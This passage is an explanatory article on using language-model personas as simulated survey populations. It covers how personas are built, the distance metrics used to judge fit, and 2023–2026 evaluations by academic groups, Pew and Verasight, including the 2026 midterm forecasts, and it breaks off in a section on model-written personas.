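# Language-model personas as simulated populations: how they are built, matched to real people and evaluated

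## Personas, simulated populations and how their fit is measured

A simulated population is a set of language-model agents that stand for a real group of people, such as the voters of a country or the customers of a firm. To build one, a researcher writes a description of a person, called a persona, which can contain demographic facts, a biography, past survey answers or a mixture of these. The researcher gives the persona to a language model together with a question, records the answer, and repeats the process with other personas until there are enough answers to read like the results of a survey.

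Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers use the method for purposes that carry very different risks. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between testing a questionnaire before real people see it, filling gaps in data from real respondents, and replacing the respondents altogether. They consider replacement particularly risky. It substitutes a model's estimates of what people might say for a record of what people said.

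Researchers use several terms for language-model simulations of people. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines a role-playing agent as a language model that receives a persona and a task and simulates the behaviour of the person described. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers from a model that was given the characteristics of respondents. The term comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), the study that started this line of work. Rothschild and colleagues prefer "synthetic responses" because no people have been sampled. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as an agent built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would.

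### From a persona to an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A persona works by changing the text that precedes the answer, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers. A short example:

> *Persona:* You are a 46-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, work as a care assistant, earn about $38,000 a year and rent your home. You go to church most weeks and think of yourself as a political moderate.
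>
> *Question:* Compared with what it does now, should the government do (1) less, (2) the same or (3) more to reduce differences in income? Choose one.

Research groups word personas differently. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, so that the model continues a text in which someone introduces themselves. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, instruct the model to answer as if it were a member of a group, such as a person born and raised in Germany. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, add an instruction to act as a political scientist who predicts the answer. A model retains nothing between separate calls, so every call must include the persona. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of simulated social media users, puts it in each call's system prompt (the standing instructions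 before the question).

A survey question requires one of the listed options, but a model may reply with a paragraph. Ahnert and colleagues group the methods for handling this into types, and *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, offers the same types. A researcher can skip the written reply and read the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that begin each option. The researcher can instead restrict the output to the listed options. In a variant of this, the model states a percentage for every option. Finally, the researcher can let the model write freely and then have a model sort the text into one of the options.

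This choice can change the result. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 20, 70 and 10 per cent to "less", "the same" and "more" for the woman in Ohio. If a researcher always takes the most probable option, a hundred personas like hers will all answer "the same". If the researcher instead draws answers at random according to the probabilities, about 20 will answer "less", 70 "the same" and 10 "more".

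### From answers to a population

Researchers commonly collect simulated answers in one of two ways. The first is to ask many different personas once each. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) does this with profiles of more than ten thousand real respondents to a European survey. The second is to prompt the model repeatedly with a single group description. Williams and colleagues do this to draw 500 answers per question for each group. In both cases, an option's simulated share is its count divided by the number of valid answers. For the human share, analysts weight the respondents because real surveys reach some people more easily than others.

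The mix of personas matters as much as their answers. Argyle and colleagues put this as a formula, in which V is an answer and B a backstory (their word for the text that describes the respondent):

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

The model supplies the first factor, the probability of the answer given the backstory. The second factor, how common that backstory is, should come from a known population, because the people whose writing fills a model's training data are not a cross-section of any country. Suppose 70 per cent of renter personas and 40 per cent of homeowner personas answer "more". If renters make up 30 per cent of the population, the overall share answering "more" is 49 per cent. If the researcher had instead made 60 per cent of the personas renters, the share would be 58 per cent, even though each group answered at the same rate. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, argue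 for this reason that careful prompting cannot correct a simulation whose personas misrepresent the target population.

### Where a persona gets its content

Chen and colleagues observe that a persona can be one sentence or the log of a two-hour interview. They group its contents into six categories: demographic information, beliefs and values, psychological traits, activity history, skills and expertise, and social relationships. No existing source covers all six for a whole population, so researchers build personas in different ways.

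The most direct way to build personas is from the records of real survey respondents. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* randomly selects respondents from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and copies their demographics, ideology, voting behaviour and favourite television programmes. Respondents also rate parties and organisations on a "thermometer". Anything rated 90 or above goes on a list of things the persona loves, and anything rated 10 or below goes on a list of things it hates. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, similarly makes a character card for each of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. A big advantage of this method is that the model's answers can be compared with the real person's. However, a persona must not contain the answer the model is supposed to predict, so D'Ecclesiis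 and colleagues leave every response used in their outcome measures out of the profiles.

Census data cover more people in less depth. A researcher can draw age, sex, race and place of residence for as many people as needed, but census data do not include attitudes such as trust in the courts. Many pipelines therefore have a language model write the rest. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one version of the persona has only four lines, giving sex, age, education and income. In another version, a model expands those lines into a description of 120 to 150 words with a name, hobbies, a family situation and a most memorable experience. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also uses a model to fill out a census-based skeleton. The added details are not measured. They come from the model's associations with, for example, a 46-year-old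 woman on a low income, so any skew in those associations enters the simulated population before any questions are asked.

Other projects build personas from text that people wrote or spoke themselves. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) groups social media posts by author, drops authors with fewer than six posts, and has a model condense each remaining author's posts into a short narrative persona. A second model then checks the persona against the posts. People who post a lot don't represent the general population, and that bias has to be corrected separately. Interviews give the richest material about a single person but cost the most to collect. Researchers use them mainly for digital twins, sometimes together with long questionnaires.

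### Marginal and joint distributions

A persona's traits have to fit together, whichever route supplies them. A marginal distribution gives how often each trait occurs by itself, such as the percentage of adults who are over 65, while a joint distribution gives how often combinations of traits occur. Published census tables mostly contain marginals, and a researcher who draws each trait separately from them can produce personas that match almost no real people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.

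Suppose that 1 per cent of adults earn that much and 10 per cent cannot afford insurance. Independent draws would give both traits to 0.1 per cent of personas, so a population of 100,000 would contain about a hundred of these impossible people. The income and insurance tables would each be correct, and only a table that crosses the two would expose the error.

The remedy is to copy whole records. The US Census Bureau also releases files with one anonymous row per person, and Ye and colleagues point out that drawing complete rows preserves the joint distribution. This works only for the columns in the file. Once a model adds a political opinion or a hobby, the relationship between the new trait and the existing ones again comes from the model rather than the census data.

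Fit also depends on the joint distribution of answers, meaning how answers to different questions vary together. A simulation might reproduce the level of support for each of two policies but miss that real people who favour one tend to oppose the other. Williams and colleagues check for this by calculating the correlation between every pair of questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then comparing the two sets. Analysts who want to know which opinions go together need this check even when the simulation matches each question's totals.

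### Totals, groups and individuals

A company that calls its simulated population "accurate" could mean at least three things. The overall distribution of answers may match real people's. The differences between subgroups, such as the gap between young and old, may match. Or each agent may give the same answer as the person it was modelled on. A population can easily match in one of these ways but not another.

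Take 100 people, half of them women, and a yes-or-no question. In reality 50 people say yes: 40 of the women and 10 of the men. Simulation A tosses a fair coin for everybody. Simulation B knows the rate of yes answers among women and among men, and hands out that number of yeses at random within each group. With average luck the results are these:

| | Yes, all 100 | Yes, 50 women | Yes, 50 men | Individuals correct |
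|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 40 | 10 | |
| Simulation A | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Simulation B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 68 |

Simulation A matches the total perfectly but gets half of the individuals wrong and erases a gap of 60 percentage points between women and men. Simulation B reproduces the gap but still gets 32 people wrong. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in general form. Randomly shuffling simulated answers among the people they belong to leaves the total unchanged, but the answers then contain no information about any particular person. Conversely, if every simulated score on a 100-point scale is ten points too high, the distribution and every individual score are wrong, but the agents still rank people in perfect order, and a modest number of human answers would be enough to find and remove the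 shift.

Which target matters depends on the use. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call the match with the overall distribution distributional validity, the match with group differences and other relationships substantive validity, and the match with individuals predictive validity. Forecasting a referendum requires matching the distribution, studying the generation gap requires matching group differences, and filling in a question that a respondent skipped requires matching the individual. They do not merge the three into one score, arguing that any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide a failure on the property a user needs.

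There is also a real conflict between the targets, which better models would not make disappear. Imagine 100 people who share an identical persona, of whom 60 favour a policy and 40 oppose it. The best guess for each of them is "favour". That gets 60 individuals right and produces a population without any opponents. Drawing each answer at random with a 60 per cent chance of "favour" produces the right distribution, but on average only 52 individuals come out right. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trace this to the law of total variance, where Y is the answer and X the persona:

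Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term on the right is the spread between people with different personas, and the second is the spread among people who share a persona. A method that predicts the average answer for each persona retains only the first term, so its predictions vary less than people's answers do, even if it predicts every average correctly. Richer personas shrink the second term, because fewer people share each one, but they are unlikely to bring it to zero.

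### Measuring the distance

To compare two distributions, let P(r) be the share of humans who choose option r, and Q(r) the share of simulated answers.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

It equals the share of answers that would have to change option for the two distributions to agree, and runs from 0 to 1.

Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the least average distance that answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For options one step apart, it is the sum of the differences between the cumulative shares, where F(r) and G(r) are the shares of human and simulated answers at option r or below:

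W = Σ |F(r) − G(r)|

The SD ratio compares spread only:

SD ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers ÷ standard deviation of human answers

A ratio below 1 means under-dispersion: the simulated answers vary less than the human ones.

Suppose that humans split 30/40/30 over the three options of the income question, and a simulation splits 10/80/10. Both means are 2, so comparing averages does not reveal the difference. The shares differ by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and half their sum gives a total variation distance of 0.4. The cumulative shares are 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for the humans and 0.1, 0.9 and 1 for the simulation, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The two distances are equal because 40 per cent of the answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other, each by a single step. The human variance is 0.6 and the simulated variance is 0.2, so the SD ratio is √(0.2/0.6),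 or about 0.58.

Two other simulations of the same humans show how much any one of these numbers can leave out:

| Simulated split (humans 30/40/30) | Mean | Total variation | Wasserstein | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/80/10 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 50/0/50 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.29 |
| 10/40/50 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.86 |

A public whose answers have moved to the middle and a public with no middle answers get the same mean and the same two distances, so only the SD ratio separates them. The last row has the same Wasserstein distance because a fifth of the answers have moved from one end of the scale to the other. That row appears to fit best of the three on total variation distance, which counts a move from "less" to "more" as no worse than a move to the neighbouring option. This is correct for unordered options, such as political parties, so Williams and colleagues use total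 variation for unordered questions and Wasserstein for ordered ones.

The SD ratio can also miss a complete reversal of opinion. If humans split 60/30/10 across three options and a simulation splits 10/30/60, the ratio is still a perfect 1. More spread isn't always an improvement either, since random noise raises the ratio as readily as real diversity does. Özkan reports the ratio alongside a score based on total variation distance, without combining them, because a simulation can score well and still lose variety. For example, if humans split 6/22/44/22/6 across five options and a simulation splits 0/22/56/22/0, the total variation distance is only 0.12, or 88 points out of 100 on Özkan's scale. But the simulation has no one at either extreme, and the SD ratio is 0.69.

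Published scores also depend on which distance researchers use and whether they scale it. Williams and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale, so that questions with three options and questions with ten become comparable. In the 10/80/10 example, this turns 0.4 into 0.2. Some researchers then subtract the distance from 1 and call the result alignment. For the same data, alignment would be 0.8 with the scaled Wasserstein distance and 0.6 with total variation.

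A distance also needs a baseline for comparison. Two random samples of the same human population will differ a little, so it is unreasonable to expect a distance of zero. Ahnert and colleagues estimate the achievable match for a group by repeatedly drawing a third of the human respondents. For individual answers, they set a floor by shuffling the human responses among the respondents, which shows how many matches arise by chance.

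### Leakage

All of these comparisons use human answers already collected, and many of those answers are on the internet. The model's training data may therefore include a test's true results, which is called leakage. A model trained on the result of an election can reproduce it from memory, and the match is then no evidence of how well the same simulation would do on a question nobody has yet asked. Özkan distinguishes recall from simulation in this way.

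Researchers usually guard against leakage by testing models on events that came after their training data. Ahnert and colleagues use older American and German election surveys, which may be in the training data, and survey results from the 2025 German federal election, which are unlikely to be. A model can't have memorised the result of an event that came after its training data, but it may have memorised the opinion polls and earlier elections that made the result easy to guess, so a simulation should also have to beat a forecast based on those.

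## Silicon samples: giving a model the demographics of real respondents

Before *Out of One, Many*, researchers mostly treated a language model's bias as a single lean that they ought to measure and remove. Argyle and colleagues argued that the biases are finer-grained than that. The training text comes from many kinds of people, so a model picks up how opinions go together among evangelical farmers as well as among graduate students, and a suitable backstory can bring out one pattern or the other. They named this property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in a particular human group. They set four criteria for it:

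- Human readers cannot tell the model's answers from people's answers.
- Readers can work out the main facts of the backstory from the answers (backward continuity).
- The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
- The links between ideas, demographics and behaviour match the links in human data (pattern correspondence).

The researchers tested GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that continued text and was not trained as a chatbot. In one experiment, the model and a group of people each listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans. Human judges thought that people had written about 62 per cent of the human lists and 61 per cent of the model's lists. Another experiment used records from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES). For each respondent, the researchers wrote a first-person backstory that gave race, gender,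 age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. Each backstory ended in an unfinished sentence about voting, and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the candidates' names.

The correlation between individuals' simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012 and 0.94 in 2020. GPT-3's training data ended before the 2020 election, so the model could not have recalled the result. But the overall simulated vote share was least accurate in 2020, when about 47 per cent of the simulated vote went to Donald Trump, against 41 per cent among the ANES respondents.

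The backstories also made the task easier than it looks, because they included party identification. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a rule that predicts everyone votes for their own party's candidate would produce a high correlation too. That rule gives no prediction for independents, and GPT-3 predicted their votes poorly.

### Averages, variation and the most common answer

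In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues examined whose views a model expresses without a persona. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They used Wasserstein distance to compare the probabilities that nine models assigned to the options with the human answers. Every human group was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Models further trained on human raters' preferences moved towards the views of liberal and highly educated people.

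The researchers then added personas, which usually brought a model's answers closer to those of the group in question, but the groups it had represented badly at the start mostly remained the worst represented.

The next major test used ChatGPT, which came out after Argyle and colleagues' experiments. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave it personas copied from ANES respondents and asked for "thermometer" ratings of social and political groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, but that is a generous standard because people's ratings often differ by 20 points or more. The simulated ratings also varied less than the human ones.

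Political scientists use such data mainly to estimate relationships, such as how much warmer older people feel towards the police when income and party are held constant. They use regressions, which give each characteristic a coefficient for its separate effect. When Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on both datasets, 48 per cent of the coefficients differed significantly. About a third of those had the opposite sign, which would lead a researcher to conclude that a characteristic makes people warmer when it makes them colder. Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes to the prompt's wording changed the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. According to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), later research has generally cited the study as an example of success, even though it found that results got worse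 when the personas left out party and ideology.

Why do simulated answers vary so little? Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, propose an explanation. (*Das Man* is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" of received opinion.) They built 395 personas from every combination of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the 2020 ANES, and put two questions to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, one on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants. For each persona they calculated a match rate, where p is the share of the real group that chose an option and q is the model's probability for it:

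U = Σ p × q

U is the chance that an answer drawn from the model agrees with one drawn from the group. Like any count of correctly predicted individuals, it is highest when the model always gives the group's most common answer, and this shows in the results, here averaged with each group weighted by its size:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the group's most common answer | 0.56 | 0.59 |
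| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Exact copy of the group's answers | 0.44 | 0.45 |

GPT-4 scores higher than a perfect simulation would, but the order reverses if all 395 groups count equally. On abortion, GPT-4 then scores 0.55 and a perfect simulation 0.70. This is probably because the groups average only about 16 respondents, and very small groups are often unanimous. The models put nearly all their probability on one option in 80 to 100 per cent of the groups, while real opinion was that lopsided in only 30 to 40 per cent.

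Li and colleagues argue that training produces this concentration. If a share p of people hold a belief and the model expresses it with probability q, the chance that the model matches a randomly chosen person is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This chance rises with q at a rate of 2p − 1, so when most people hold the belief, the model matches most often by always expressing it. They call this explanation the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis.

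The derivation depends on training that rewards matches, but a language model's initial training instead penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. That penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. The hypothesis therefore fits better with the later training on human preferences, which all four of these models had gone through and the original GPT-3 had not. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Out of One, Many*, reported in 2025 that such training suppresses minority opinions.

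Li and colleagues found another problem, which they call structural inconsistency. A model's simulated answers for men and women may not add up to its answers for everyone, although they always do in a real survey, because each level of detail requires a different prompt. When given no persona, or one with only sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama most often answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. This was also the most common answer in the ANES, chosen by about half of respondents. When given the most detailed personas, which also included religion, the models most often answered that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

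### Two polling organisations test the method

By 2026 companies were selling silicon samples. Tangermann, in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, reported that the news site Axios had corrected a story that presented results from the simulation firm Aaru as a poll of American adults. Some of the favourable evidence comes from companies with an interest in the method. In a 2025 paper, Maier, Aslak and colleagues, most of them at the consultancy PyMC Labs, reported that synthetic consumers reached 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability on surveys about personal care products. This means the simulated ratings matched the human ranking of the products nearly as well as a repeat of the human survey would have. A ranking may be all a manufacturer needs to choose among ten toothpaste concepts. But a ranking can be accurate even if all the scores are too high, so the 90 per cent figure gives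 little support to a claim that, say, 43 per cent of the public would buy a particular toothpaste.

Most of the critical evidence from 2026 comes from Pew Research Center and the survey company Verasight. Both organisations' work depends on interviewing real people, so neither would gain from finding that silicon sampling works. Verasight sells access to its panel. Pew is a non-profit, and Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, states its policy as "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". In a question-and-answer article, Pew discussed silicon sampling alongside fake and careless respondents as developments that might seem to doom polling. Verasight has at least published its prompts and question wordings and reported the questions on which simulation did well.

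In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew built AI "digital twins" from profile information and tested whether the twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The concentration that Li and colleagues measured would produce both errors. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support a policy. If every persona gives its group's majority answer, support becomes 100 per cent in the first group and zero in the second, and the gap grows from 20 points to 100.

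Verasight's experiments began in 2025 with Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, which turned the demographics and party identity of 1,500 panel members into personas. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. The best result on Trump's approval rating was about four points off, an error that an ordinary poll might have. But the model had misclassified about 20 per cent of real disapprovers as approvers. If disapprovers make up half of a sample, that alone would raise approval by ten points, so errors in the other direction must have cancelled much of the effect. Errors reached 30 points in small subgroups. On an unfamiliar question about loosening local zoning rules to build more homes, the simulation put the wrong side in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

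The personas may have been too thin, so Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, added official records of whether each person had voted, the person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs, an instruction to reason step by step, and a newer model, GPT-5. They compared four combinations on three questions, and a different combination was the most accurate on each. The one that came within a point of the human answers on voting intention for Congress was the worst of the four on Trump's approval. Even with all the additions, the error on immigration was 11.3 points. A firm that advertises its accuracy could therefore have tuned its prompts until they reproduced the last election and made its other estimates worse in the process.

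### The strongest version Verasight could build

Having failed with simple personas, Verasight tried to give the method its best chance. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a system called THESEUS that works in five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the individual records of the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey. Each agent inherits a real combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location.
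2. Add facts about the local area: its median income, racial composition and 2020 presidential vote.
3. Predict the agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of its own finances and main source of news. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews supply these predictions.
4. Give the profile to GPT-5.4 and ask for the probability of every option on 16 survey questions.
5. Weight the agents so that their demographics and political attitudes match known totals.

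Morris and colleagues compared the output with the answers of the same 15,000 people. This gave the simulation an advantage, because its attitudes came from the same panel as the answers used to test it. The simulation was also not especially cheap, since they estimate that this many interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

Their error measure is the average gap between the simulated and human shares across a question's answer options. Its mean over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. Averaging over options makes the simulation look more accurate on questions with many options, so the last column of this table converts the errors into total variation distance.

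| Question | Options | Mean error (points) | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

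The researchers estimated the error of a real poll of 1,000 people by repeatedly drawing that many respondents at random and measuring how far each sample's results differed from those of the full 15,000. THESEUS's error was close to this level on voting intention and Trump's approval, but not on most of the other questions. On the question about the Venezuela strike, nearly a third of the simulated answers were in the wrong answer category. The strike happened after GPT-5.4's training, so the model's only information about it was the description in the question.

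Adding more agents does little to fix this. When Verasight increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. More agents reduce random sampling error, but they all depend on the same model and share its mistaken associations. The usual margin of error is therefore misleading for a simulated poll. For 5,000 respondents, the textbook formula gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way, far less than the actual average error of 6.7 points.

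The errors were larger by party than in the totals, averaging 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents across all questions. THESEUS pulled partisans towards an even split, so its Democrats leaned left too little and its Republicans leaned right too little. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, which is how THESEUS could get Trump's overall approval nearly right.

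Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated group differences, while Verasight's understated partisan ones. How the answers were collected could explain some of the difference. A persona that must choose one option tends to give its group's typical answer, which widens gaps. THESEUS asked for probabilities, and a model that spreads probability across several options will narrow the gaps. If so, a user can't assume that simulated gaps are always too wide or always too narrow.

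Having the model reason about an agent's party, past vote and habits before answering reduced THESEUS's average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Shifting the agents' answers halfway towards the model's own estimate of national opinion helped with recent events, though it partly replaces the simulated individuals with a forecast of the overall result. Giving the agents a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because the agents all moved towards the national picture in the briefing and became more alike. Combining a GPT model with Anthropic's Claude changed almost nothing, which suggests that the two models make many of the same errors.

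It is hard to determine how much of the remaining error comes from the language model. Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the predicted attitudes in step 3 and the other 3.0 to the model, but this split is rough because errors from different steps can offset each other as well as add up. Some of the error could also come from the researchers' guess about how many people lack an opinion. In their published prompt, they tell the model to expect 18 to 35 per cent "don't know" answers on little-discussed policies, and they name DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation as topics many Americans have never considered. Four of the five worst results are for questions on these topics.

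### Why familiar, polarised questions are easiest

Verasight's widest test used 52 questions from pollsters and market researchers on politics, health care, education, technology and everyday life. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared the answers of 2,000 adults with those of GPT-5.2 personas of the same adults. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care.

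The differences between individual questions were larger still. The simulation was only 2.5 points off on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, and 3.8 points off on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. There was no history of polling on Trump Land, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised the answer. But the answer depends largely on how people feel about Trump, and each persona included the person's 2024 vote. The error was 30 points on whether people had experienced inadequate medical care, and 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones.

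Morris and Leff draw two conditions from this pattern. The model must have information about how groups differ on the subject, and the groups must differ in a predictable way. Presidential approval meets both conditions. American media publish thousands of polls on it, usually broken down by party, and party, ideology and past vote captured more than 95 per cent of the variance in approval in the THESEUS study. If a researcher gets the mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents right, and the model has learned roughly how each group feels, the estimate of overall approval will be close.

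By contrast, a persona can't be used to predict who has had bad medical care, because patients of the same age, income and party have had different doctors. In terms of the law of total variance, most of the variation is among people who share a persona. A model could still get the total right by spreading the national share of people with such an experience across the personas. But the total would then depend entirely on the model's background knowledge of that share, which may be limited for an experience that pollsters rarely ask about. The same reasoning explains why Verasight's earlier test on brand awareness and new products went worse than its political tests.

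The model did so badly on questions that allow several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. In one, respondents chose which animals they thought they could defeat unarmed, from a house cat to a velociraptor. The model usually picked only one or two obvious options. Across all such questions, it never selected 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 per cent of the human respondents picked.

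These results weaken the method's commercial appeal. It works best on questions that other organisations already poll every week, whose answers a client could look up for free. But clients who pay for research usually want to know about a new product or an event from last month.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Leakage could explain part of even the good results on approval and party vote. The US midterms of November 2026 offered a test on results that no model had seen, though one that was difficult for everybody. Shortly before the vote, *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) listed synthetic surveys among the complications, along with fake respondents and unknowns about the election itself.

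Verasight extended its system to 14 competitive Senate races. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million combinations of characteristics, which it had adjusted to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. A GPT-6 model supplied the probabilities of voting for each party, and the researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares them with polling averages from the same day, using the early returns:

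| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. It is measured on the margin between the two parties, so if one party's share is four points too high and the other's is four points too low, the error is eight points. Compared with the 1.8 points from the THESEUS study, these figures therefore look worse than they are.

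The polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation, though they also did poorly in this election. Most of the difference comes from the shared lean. The squared error equals the squared lean plus the squared scatter around it, so removing the lean leaves a scatter of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The simulation was nearly as good as the polls at predicting which states would be better or worse for a party, but less good at predicting the national mood. This may be partly because the personas were adjusted to the 2024 electorate, and opinion had since moved towards the Democrats. Fourteen races on a single night are too few to show which method is better in general, and the number of winners called correctly differed by only one state.

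Verasight also checked the simulated voters against group estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation mostly got the direction of demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The largest errors were among young people, people who had not voted in 2024 and independents who lean to neither party, a group that can decide a close race. GPT-3's simulated votes had also been least accurate for independents, and after six years of better models, it was still hard to predict votes for personas without a party.

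In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate more of a respondent's thinking. They drew on research into how people answer survey questions, in which respondents understand the question, search their memory, form a judgement and choose a response. Their personas had biographies, memories of notable events and, in some cases, exposure to current news, and decided in separate stages whether to vote and for whom. (Model-written biographies can by themselves push opinions in one direction.) The researchers ran one weekly wave of questions about the House of Representatives elections, then estimated how each type of voter would behave and weighted the types by their numbers in the population.

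The additions moved the forecast towards the Democrats compared with personas that had only demographics. Judging by the polls, this was the right direction, but the forecast went much too far, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points against 8.7 in the polling average. The polling average is itself imperfect. If House polls leaned as far towards the Republicans as the Senate averages did, the true lead would have been about 12.5 points and the simulation's error about six. Personas that formed their judgement from news favoured the Democrats more than those without it, although the uncertainty was large.

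In the same election, Verasight's simulation leaned towards the Republicans and the political scientists' simulation leaned towards the Democrats. If a campaign had used the error in one simulation to correct the other, it would have made the other less accurate.

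## Personas written by a language model

Jonaitis and colleagues gave their simulated voters biographies and made several other additions, and their forecast was ten points more Democratic than the polling average. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* examines the effect of model-written descriptions alone. Li and colleagues, a Columbia University group separate from the one behind *Das Man*, described the same people in four increasingly detailed ways and compared the answers.

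The first tier contains only age, sex, race and state, which the researchers draw from census data with the joint distribution intact. A language model then fills in a table of objective attributes, such as education and occupation, mostly by choosing from listed options. For the third tier it adds subjective attributes in its own words, including political views and hobbies. The fourth tier is a free biography. The paper follows one invented woman through all of them:

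| Tier | Content |
|---|---|
| Census facts | Female, 32, Hispanic, Texas |
| Objective table | Adds Mexican ancestry, Spanish at home, an education in business administration, and a full-time job as a financial analyst |
| Subjective table | Adds moderate ideology, independent politics, personality scores, reading and volunteering, and a habit of correcting people's grammar |
| Biography | The story of "Elena Moreno", who grew up in a Mexican-American household and excelled in her education |

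Only the first row comes from data. Elena's biography is plausible on its own, but if the model makes most women like her financial analysts, the simulated Texas population will have too many college graduates, who have lately voted more Democratic than other Americans.

Li and colleagues drew 1,000 people per state. Six open models each wrote the other three tiers, so each person has up to 19 descriptions, for a total of about a million. The models then answered questions as these personas, with an instruction to stay unbiased and faithful to the description. Rewording the instruction in several ways to stress neutrality made no substantial difference.

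### Every state votes Democratic

In one test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in the 2024 presidential election. The simulated state results were closest to the real ones when the personas contained only census facts. They moved left with each tier of added detail. With full biographies, Kamala Harris won every state, including Wyoming, where about 72 per cent of real voters chose Donald Trump.

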